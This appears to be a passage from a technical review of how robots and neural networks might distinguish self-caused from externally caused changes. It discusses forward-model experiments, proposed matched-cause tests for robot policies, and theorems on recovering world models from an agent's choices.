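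Lang and colleagues then ran 20 trials in which NAO performed the same movement twice, once with only its arm in view and once with outside movement in the scene, such as a human hand. They scored each frame by the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual brightness of its pixels. The error was higher with the outside movement in all 20 trials, and significantly so in 18. Across all trials, it averaged 27.3 with the outside movement and 15.3 without it. In the other two trials, NAO's arm was close to the camera and hid the outside movement for more than half of the frames. When they analysed only the frames in which the outside movement was visible, the differences in these two trials were also significant.

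The significance tests treat every frame as a separate observation, but frames a thirtieth of a second apart are almost identical, so the p-values are too small. The error was higher in all 20 trials, which is better evidence because the chance of that would be about one in a million if the outside mover made no difference.

*Prerequisites for an Artificial Self* (2020), a review, cites the study as evidence that prediction errors can help a robot distinguish events it caused from those others caused. However, the images in the two conditions did not match. The model had trained on NAO's arm against a plain background, so a motionless hand would probably also have raised the error. The experiment shows that the model detects something other than the arm, but showing that it detects movement by someone else would require a control with a still hand.

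The model's prediction error would also be misleading if someone else moved the arm. Lang and colleagues describe the model's input as a motor command, but they trained it on the difference between successive joint readings. If a person lifted NAO's arm, the joint readings would change as they would in a voluntary movement. The model would predict the image correctly, and the low error would wrongly suggest that NAO had moved by itself.

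Georgie and colleagues distinguish two parts of the minimal self, the sense of ownership (whose body it is) and the sense of agency (who caused the action). A matched-cause test concerns agency. When someone lifts a robot's arm, the arm still belongs to the robot, but the robot didn't cause the movement.

A recent system shows how well a robot can solve the ownership problem. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, trained a network to match a humanoid's joint readings to the outline of its body in a camera image. Nobody labelled which outline was the robot's. The network learned that some outline in the current image should fit the current joint readings, while outlines from other moments usually should not. Chen and colleagues tested it on scenes with a robot and a person and on simulated scenes with two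 robots of the same build. They also gave the images and joint angles to general vision-language models. Guessing would be right half the time:

| System | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' network | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |

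In the scenes with two identical robots, a model can't use appearance to tell which one is the robot in question. LLaVA's accuracy fell to chance in these scenes, so it had probably relied on appearance. The accuracy of Chen and colleagues' own network hardly changed. But that network also uses joint readings, so it would identify the robot's body equally well if someone else were moving the robot.

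The timing of movements is closer to evidence of agency. Georgie and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that learned the typical delay between its arm commands and the resulting visible motion, then used that delay to identify its own body parts. Timing also affects what people feel. When participants used one hand to control a robot that touched their other hand, the touch felt more ticklish the longer it lagged behind the movement.

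Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, used timing and position together in a mirror experiment with TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot waved its hand left and right with random pauses of up to three seconds. It learned a forward model that predicted where the moving hand would appear in the image for given joint angles. A separate classifier, trained beforehand, estimated whether the direction of visible motion fitted the arm's current movement. The program accumulated evidence over time:

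evidence = evidence so far + log p(hand position | joint angles) + log p(motion fits the action)

Lanillos and colleagues placed the TIAGo robot at 10 random positions in front of a mirror and ran 10 trials at each. The program correctly classified the reflection as TIAGo's own in all 100 trials. When TIAGo faced a similar robot that made the same movements with different random pauses, the program could not learn a reliable forward model and correctly classified the other robot as separate from TIAGo. It also correctly distinguished TIAGo from a person who tried to copy its movements.

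If the other robot moved in perfect synchrony, however, the program would mistake it for TIAGo. Lanillos and colleagues note that people, too, would feel in control of an arm that always moved in step with their commands. The program would receive the same evidence as it does from a mirror, and no system could do better with that information. A policy would face the same problem in a simulator that let the gripper pass through the cup but moved the cup as the push would have. An error there would not show that the policy fails to separate causes. The random pauses are a useful safeguard because another mover can match them only by copying the robot's commands.

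In both the NAO and the TIAGo experiments, engineers built the forward model and wrote the program that compared its predictions with the images. The experiments show that a robot with a forward model can use it to identify its own movements, at least in simple scenes. A test of a policy must determine whether training produced a forward model at all, and whether any part of the network compares the model's predictions with the images.

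### A small network that acts on its own input

*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) examines whether this separation can emerge during training. A recurrent network with 192 hidden units predicts a four-channel signal, where each channel is a sum of two sine waves plus noise. The network also produces an action a, which adds 2a to the first channel, so the network causes part of the change in that channel.

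To measure how much the action matters for prediction, Ye attached two predictors to the network's state. One also receives the action and the other does not. Agency gain is the difference in their squared errors:

agency gain = ‖o − ô_world‖² − ‖o − ô_self‖²

The next observation is o, ô_self is the prediction made with the action, and ô_world is the prediction made without it. Suppose the action is 0.5, which raises the first channel by 1, and both predictions are otherwise correct. If ô_world is based on an average action of zero, its error is 1 and the error of ô_self is 0, so the agency gain is 1.

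Agency gain depends on how much the action varies once the network's state is known. If both predictors are otherwise perfect, the average gain is 2² × Var(a | state). When the state completely determines the action, the predictor without the action can infer it from the state, and the gain is zero however strongly the action affects the signal. Ye ran into a version of this problem when training the action directly to increase the gain, which made the action almost constant and the gain disappear. Choosing among four candidate actions at each step worked better, reducing the prediction error by 84% on average across five runs. Robot policies choose their actions largely from the image, so agency gain could be close to zero even for a policy with a large influence on its surroundings, unless the experimenter adds noise to the actions.

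A positive gain doesn't show that the predictor relies on the action at the moment of testing. Ye therefore replaced the predictor's action input with zero while the real action continued to affect the signal. The error became 17.3 times as large, which suggests that the prediction depended on the action. This ratio is informative only when the actions vary. After a training phase with random actions, it was 0.95 because the untrained action policy produced actions close to zero, so replacing them with zero changed little. Nearly constant actions produced false positives, with ratios as high as 140, because the predictor had built the constant into its output and replacing the input with zero disrupted the prediction.

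Ye also compared two groups of networks. In the causal group, the network's state determined the action, which caused part of the signal. In the control group, random numbers with the same average, variance and correlation over time replaced the action, so the signal changed in statistically similar ways without the network causing the changes. When Ye disconnected the action for 2,000 steps, the causal network recovered to 74.8% of its original prediction accuracy and the control to 57.2%.

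In a further experiment, Ye trained both networks to encode whether an action was under way. After this training, a classifier could detect this from the networks with 95.3% accuracy in the causal group and 91.9% in the control group. Ye then removed the training signal, froze all the weights and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was 94.9% in the causal group and 53.9%, close to chance, in the control group. Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own action only if that representation is useful for prediction.

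The difference is large, but the explanation doesn't fit the procedure well, because frozen weights cannot lose information when a training signal stops. The control network's accuracy may instead have depended on continual small adjustments during training, which would also explain why it collapsed when they ended. Most of Ye's results come from a single representative run. Both experiments also compare two networks with different histories, whereas a matched-cause test requires one network to distinguish two causes.

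The result most relevant to probing is what Ye calls the encoding gap. Ye alternated periods of action and inaction and trained the network to encode three conditions: acting, having acted within the last 50 steps, and having been inactive for longer. A probe recognised the "recently acted" condition only 12.3% of the time, even though Ye reports that the network fully compensated for its own actions when predicting. Stronger actions barely helped, and neither did a more complex probe. Ye then gave the network one more input, a running average of the size of its past actions:

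trace(t) = 0.95 · trace(t−1) + 0.05 · |a(t)|

Recognition rose to 56.5%. Part of this improvement is expected, because the trace nearly contains the answer. The trace falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value over the 50 steps, so an intermediate value indicates a recent action.

The network in the 12.3% experiment received only the four signals, and its actions were random, so it had no direct information about what it had just done. This may account for some of the gap. But in a later configuration, the predictor that received the action cut the error by about 81% with or without the trace, so it did not need the trace to use the action. A failed probe for "the robot just acted" therefore does not show that a policy's predictions ignore the robot's actions.

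Ye's network has fewer than 100,000 parameters, and its action always affects the same channel, usually at once. A robot's action affects different pixels depending on where the arm is, and its result may appear only after the object has been lifted or has fallen. Ye's task is also easier because the action is large enough to cause most of the variation in its channel. When Ye tried a two-dimensional environment in which the network had to learn to move purposefully, all five versions failed. The network also could not identify which other agent had caused a change.

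### Running the test on a VLA or a WAM

No published study seems to have run a matched-cause test on a VLA or a WAM, but recent benchmarks contain some of the necessary parts. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 policies on 8,000 pairs of episodes. The actions in each pair were identical until an external change, such as a moved target or camera, occurred in one of the episodes. Success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Because every change was external, the comparison measures how well a policy copes with a change, not whether it registers the cause.

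*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) adds runs in which the change is already present when an instruction begins. Changes to what the robot sees, such as a shifted camera, lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they occurred while the robot was moving than when they were present from the start. Because the timing of a change can alter its effect on a policy, both versions in a matched-cause test must occur at the same point in the same history. The benchmark also includes an outside push on the robot's arm, but it lacks the matching run in which the policy makes the same movement itself.

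Its method of repeating a history would also be useful. Restoring a saved state in the CALVIN simulator causes positions to drift by up to 1 cm, so Pakdamansavoji replays all the actions from the beginning in a fresh simulator. As a check, 293 replays changed nothing. Of these, 283 reproduced the original exactly, and 290 had the same outcome for every instruction.

An experimenter could record a run in which the policy moves a block, then replay the history up to that moment and send the motors the null action while the simulator moves the arm and block through the recorded poses. The policy must also receive a record of executed commands, with the null action entered at that point. CALVIN-MAX includes policies that use a recurrent memory or ten past frames, but a memory of images alone isn't enough. Robots that report the last commanded gripper position provide a simple version of the command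 record.

After the movement, a probe predicts its cause from the policy's hidden states. The experimenter should compare the probe's score with those of probes given only the images or only the commands, and should include runs in which a brake stops the arm. The lever task would be a stricter test, but a pretrained policy has probably never encountered a lever that moves a distant tray, so it might fail only because the task is unfamiliar. The experimenter could let the policy practise with the lever first, as long as the practice doesn't train it to identify the connected tray.

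A robot's reflection moves with it, so a mirror might offer a simpler test of whether a policy recognises its own movements. The benchmark in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a policy can locate real objects when a mirror is present. Mirrors lowered the average success rates of five policies by 10.8 to 56.7 points, and some of the robots reached for reflected objects. The benchmark uses plain panels of the same shape to control for the mirror as a physical obstacle.

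A closer match is one condition of a benchmark for vision-language model agents in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026). An agent in a simulated room with one to six other agents must find out its own body colour by identifying which reflection moves with its actions, then go to a cube of that colour. It receives a short history of its actions, so it has the necessary information. But some of the other agents may share its colour, so it can mistake one of them for itself and still choose the right cube. The agents also choose from simple commands such as "turn left" and do not control an arm, so the results would be weak evidence about a VLA.

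An agent's statements about itself are also weak evidence. In the benchmark's simplest mirror condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right cube in 90.5% of episodes, but in 61.9% it named a body colour before it had seen the mirror. The inputs available to the agent also matter. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested vision-language models that controlled a simulated body using only images and a text history, without joint readings or contact signals. In one run, the agent's arm knocked over a chair that had been in plain view, and the agent did not register the contact.

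If a WAM can predict video for a given action chunk, the experimenter can also compute the predicted self-caused effect directly. The model predicts one video for the chosen chunk and another for a null chunk, and the difference between them is that effect. The experimenter then runs both chunks in the simulator and compares the simulated difference with the predicted one. As with other substituted actions, both predictions must start from the same noise, and they must also assume the same hidden circumstances, such as the speed of the belt.

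This test shows whether the model's predictions separate the robot's effects from external changes, but the experimenter does the subtraction, so the policy may never use that separation while controlling the robot. The null chunk may also be unfamiliar to the model. A WAM trained on demonstrations has mostly seen robots busy with a task, so it might predict that the cup ends up on the tray even when the arm stays still. Training videos of an idle robot beside moving objects would help the model learn what happens without its actions. They are easy to record because nobody has to operate the robot.

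## What behaviour alone can show about internal prediction

Most of the tests so far need access to a policy's hidden states, or at least its predicted images. A tester may have neither, because a company can sell a robot without releasing the network that controls it. The tester can still give the robot goals and watch what it does.

People have long disagreed about how much behaviour alone can show about internal prediction. In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a theorem titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine can act intelligently by sensing and reacting, without an internal representation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the 1970 theorem proves much less than its title suggests. It shows that, under strong assumptions,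 the best regulator always responds to the same state in the same way. This is also true of a machine that does the same thing in every state. Their own theorem assumes a more demanding kind of success.

### The theorem's assumptions and error bound

The theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability p that depends only on s, a and s′. The agent can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. It sees the complete state and chooses its actions deterministically.

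The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, each of which the agent must reach now, at the next step or eventually. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either fix a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent is competent, but they don't assume that it is optimal. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy:

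P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the maximum failure rate, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

The theorem states that anyone who can observe this agent's choices can calculate an estimate p̂ of each transition probability p, with an error of at most:

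|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For p = 0.5, n = 201 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most 0.056. The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often, but it is weak for rare events. With the same n and δ, the bound for an event with probability 0.01 is 0.011, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have no useful estimate of it.

### Recovering a probability from a switch in choice

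Suppose that the gripper is beside a cup and that a push moves the cup onto a tray with probability 0.7. The experimenter wants to recover this number without looking inside the robot. They offer it a goal with two alternatives:

- Raise the arm first. Then push the cup ten times, returning it to its starting place after each push, and have it land on the tray at most k times.
- Lower the arm first. Then do the same, but have the cup land on the tray more than k times.

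The robot can't influence how many of the ten pushes succeed. It can only decide which alternative is more likely, and its first movement reveals the decision. The experimenter repeats the question with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Better first movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Lower |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Lower |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Raise |
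| 8 | 85% | 15% | Raise |

An optimal robot first raises its arm at k = 7. Subtracting a half and dividing by the number of pushes gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. Each push requires two subgoals, one for making the push and one for its outcome, and the first movement adds another, so the goal has depth 21. The theorem bounds the error at 0.145 for an optimal agent at this depth, and the actual error is 0.05.

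A robot with a failure rate of at most 20% has to switch at the same point. It can choose the worse alternative only if that alternative's chance is at least 80% of the better one's. Neither 35% against 65% nor 38% against 62% meets that threshold. If the failure rate can be as high as 50%, the robot might first raise its arm at k = 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75.

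The experimenter can ask the same questions about the null action. If a passing belt puts the cup on the tray 10% of the time when the robot does nothing, the robot's choices should reflect that too. The effect of the push is the probability of success with the push minus the probability without it, here 60 percentage points. The method also works for actions the policy would not normally choose, because the goal specifies which action the robot must take.

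This procedure is the same for every agent and receives only the agent's choices. Unlike a trained probe, it can't supply information about the push, so that information must come from the policy.

### Testing the procedure, and agents that plan one step ahead

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, trained ten agents for each amount, and recovered the transition probabilities from their choices. With 10,000 steps, the average error was 0.066 at a goal depth of 10 and 0.032 at a depth of 100. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced it only to 0.031. With 500 steps, the error stayed at about 0.155 even for the deepest goals. The remaining error probably reflects what the agents had failed to learn.

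All the agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked reasonably well because they did well on average. However, each agent had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model already known to exist, but provides no evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model, such as a VLA, would learn a model of its environment.

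In their second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can narrow down any transition probability from the choices of an agent that considers only the next step, even if the agent is optimal for every one-step goal. Suppose that a robot must get the cup onto the tray with a single movement and always pushes it rather than pulling it. If the robot is optimal, a push is at least as likely to work as a pull, but both could work 90% of the time, 1% of the time, or never. A policy that only has to produce the next good movement likewise needs just a ranking of movements.

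### Why the theorem does not cover current robot policies

Current robot policies violate nearly all of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | Typical robot policy |
|---|---|
| Finite number of states and actions | Positions and movements vary continuously |
| The agent sees the complete state | Cameras don't show weight, friction or hidden objects |
| Every state is reachable from every other | The robot can't restore a smashed cup |
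| Transition probabilities never change | Gripper pads wear out and people react to the robot |
| No randomness in the agent's choices | Policies such as π0.5 start from random noise |
| Limited failure rate on the either-or goals | Training covers ordinary instructions |

The last violation is the most serious. If someone asked a VLA to land the cup on the tray at most six times in ten, it would output some movement, but nothing in its demonstrations resembles this request. Even ordinary unfamiliar tasks are difficult, and Zhou and colleagues' WAM initially succeeded in only 6.25% of trials on them. If the best possible agent always succeeded, the failure rate δ would be about 0.94. At depth 21, the error bound for a probability of 0.5 would then be about 0.65, which allows any estimate from 0 to 1.

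A policy that doesn't meet the assumptions may still contain a forward model. The theorem simply provides no information about it.

Researchers have since relaxed several of the assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly, provided that their failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could answer every either-or question by tossing a coin, and its answers would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents without randomness, such as a choice between three successful pushes in a row and five failed ones in a row.

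As Cifuentes acknowledges, the extension to hidden states means that an agent that can't see its surroundings can do as well as possible by moving at random until it happens to meet each condition, because the goals have no time limit. Only its first choice has to reflect the transition probability. The agent may achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an agent whose observations are always the same can be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

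*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) shows that, if the tester can reset the environment and recreate an earlier history, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough set of goals encodes a model that predicts its observations. Such a model is closer to the forward model in a robot test than a table of hidden states is. The resets can be approximate, which introduces a small, bounded error.

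Small failures also accumulate over deep goals. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to achieve each subgoal is only 37% as likely to achieve a hundred in a row. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for a suboptimal agent that acts only on the current state and its goal, no bound below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. They therefore test one transition at a time and certify only those where the agent does well. In their example with a goal depth of 100, this reduced the error bound from 5.31 to 0.67 percentage points.

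The method was also used in a simulated maze with 625 states. The agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when these were at certified transitions. When a pen and paper were at uncertified ones, it often went round in circles. The method seems useful for deciding where to trust an agent, but to issue the certificate, the tester must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it.

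In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover a model from an agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward each action will bring. Suppose a reward loses 10% of its value with every step of delay. Two squares three steps from the goal both have the value 0.9³ = 0.73, so the value of a move doesn't reveal which of them it leads to. A second goal, two steps from one square and five from the other, distinguishes them because their values for that goal are 0.81 and 0.59.

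In Reacher, a simulated arm, Letcher and colleagues recovered an accurate model from an agent with only four goals, all positions. Policies they trained entirely inside this model could also reach target speeds almost optimally. The method works with continuous states, which brings it closer to robotics. But it needs access to the agent's internal estimates, which VLAs that learn by imitation usually don't have.

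### A robot that copes with interference without predicting it

The opposite result comes from a simulated robot that often confuses its own effects with the world's. Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli*, gave a round robot two wheels and two light sensors and required it to approach a lamp and stay close. Each wheel's motor disturbs the sensor on its own side:

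reading = λ · interference(m) + (1 − λ) · light

Here m is the motor's activity, from −1 to 1, and λ is the weight given to the motor's interference in the sensor reading. Garner and Egbert used λ = 0.5. If the interference is m², the motor runs at 0.9 and the light is 0.4, the reading is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.605. A controller with an efference copy could compute the motor's share, 0.405, and subtract it. Garner and Egbert deliberately made this possible by feeding the motor signals back into the network and adding the interference so that it never hides the light completely.

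The controller was a recurrent network with ten neurons. Garner and Egbert found its settings with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly compares two candidate networks and replaces the worse one with a slightly altered copy of the better one. A network's score depended only on how close the robot stayed to the lamp, with later moments counting more. They first evolved 50 networks without interference, then continued evolving these with each of three kinds of interference.

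Without interference, the best robot drove backwards when it saw no light and forwards when it did. This kept it near the lamp, in a loop of short movements. The later robots adapted this behaviour.

The first kind of interference appeared only when a motor exceeded half power. The best robot ran its left motor in reverse at 32% to 42% of full power, while its ancestor had often run it at over 80%. This slowed the robot but kept the left sensor clear. In some trials it circled the lamp with its left side facing the light, while the right motor ran fast and caused heavy interference in the sensor that faced away. Garner and Egbert call this keeping "one eye on the prize". A controller that predicted and subtracted the interference could have kept the original speed and scored better, but the search did not find one.

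The second kind of interference was the square of the motor's activity, so the robot could not avoid it while moving. The robot kept its left motor's activity low and ran its right motor hard when the lamp came into view. The interference then amplified a strong light signal, so the robot did not need to tell the two apart.

The third kind of interference oscillated faster when the motor worked harder. The light level changed up to ten times more slowly than the interference. The evolved network set the thresholds of its sensor neurons so that their output dipped repeatedly in darkness but stayed at its maximum in bright light. The robot also changed its movement to lengthen the periods of light. None of this requires the network to predict the interference.

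To test whether the robots relied on the interference, Garner and Egbert removed it. Without the squared interference, the robot reached the lamp at only two of its 12 positions and stayed near it at one. Garner and Egbert conclude that the robot had made the interference part of its behaviour. This test is weaker than it looks, because a controller that subtracted a prediction would also fail without the interference, much as the fly with the inverted head spun. The reduced motor activity and the neurons' thresholds are better evidence, because they show how the robot could succeed without a prediction.

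Garner and Egbert accept that their task may be too easy to require an internal representation, and regard this as part of their point. In a laboratory, an experimenter can present identical stimuli with different causes, so the subject needs more than its current senses to tell them apart. But in everyday life, an animal or robot can move so that the stimuli differ.

A robot arm has similar options. If its wrist camera shakes whenever the arm moves quickly, the policy could slow down near objects, rely on a fixed camera, or ignore brief image changes. Human operators already slow down before a grasp, so a VLA could learn to do the same by copying them. It would then grasp cups reliably without ever predicting the shaking that its own movement causes.

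### How both results can be true

Richens and colleagues show what information an outsider can recover from an agent that succeeds at many goals, while Garner and Egbert describe the mechanism their robots used for one goal. The either-or procedure would not work on the light-seeking robot, because it has no goal input and only ever seeks the lamp. The theorem's agent sees the complete state, so it never has to separate light from interference.

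The theorem also leaves open how the agent makes its choices. In the 20-state environment, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. A policy could store a switching point for each one, such as k = 7 for the push. Given a test goal, it would look up the switching point and compare it with the goal's k. The procedure would recover the transition probabilities from this policy just as it would from one that simulated every push.

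This list is a crude world model, since someone could use it to simulate the environment. But the policy only compares two numbers, so it has no forward model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They prove that the policy encodes a model, but they do not claim that the agent plans with it.

As the number of situations grows, it becomes less plausible that a robot stores a separate answer for each. A robot that made good either-or choices about thousands of unfamiliar objects would probably have to compute them from something more general, such as how weight and friction affect a push. But it could still estimate the chance of success directly, without predicting the images along the way.

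### What choices can rule out

Success at a single task rules out very little, as the light-seeking robots show, but consistent choices across many goals can rule out a robot's ignorance of what its actions do. If an optimal robot switches its choice between k = 6 and k = 7, the push must succeed between about 65% and 74% of the time, so its choices contain this information however it makes them.

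Failure is harder to interpret. A robot that always bets on more than nine successes out of ten, when the true probability is 0.7, might misjudge the push's chance of success. It might also estimate that chance well but choose badly, or not understand the question. Lu, Wu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly in the real world, a tester can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as competent. For example, a robot that pushes heavy cups too gently to move them would be behaving sensibly if cups were light, but this doesn't show that it represents them as light.

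An experimenter could run a simpler choice test on a robot policy by changing the surroundings and keeping the instruction ordinary. Suppose the robot has to get a cup onto a tray. It can push the cup or press a button that delivers another one, and a display shows how often the button works. If the robot switches to the button when the display passes 70%, it is choosing as if the push works about 70% of the time. The button's known success rate gives a reference point, which is missing when an agent chooses between two actions whose success rates are unknown.

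The robot might have copied this switching point from its demonstrators. To test for this, the experimenter can put the cup on a rubber mat, which makes pushing harder, as long as the robot has never encountered that cup and mat together. If pushes now work only 40% of the time, a robot that predicts the effect of the mat should switch at about 40% before it has tried pushing the cup there.

An earlier theorem suggests why such changes are informative. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that performs close to optimally under a large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. One rubber mat is far from a large set, so a robot could pass by learning that things on rubber tend to stay put and applying this directly to its choice. Testing more surfaces, weights and obstacles would make such shortcuts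 less likely, but a tester who sees only choices can never rule out all of them.

A robot's choices also can't show when a prediction occurs or whether the robot later checks it. If nothing unexpected happens, a robot that discards its prediction immediately makes the same choices as one that compares it with the next image. Disturbing the outcome may reveal a difference, but a robot that only reacts to the new image can make the same correction as one that detected a prediction error.

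Behavioural results can still make the internal tests easier. If a robot chooses differently when a cup is on rubber than when it is on wood, an experimenter with access to the network knows to compare those scenes. They can then look for a difference in the cup's predicted movement and edit that prediction to see whether the choice changes.
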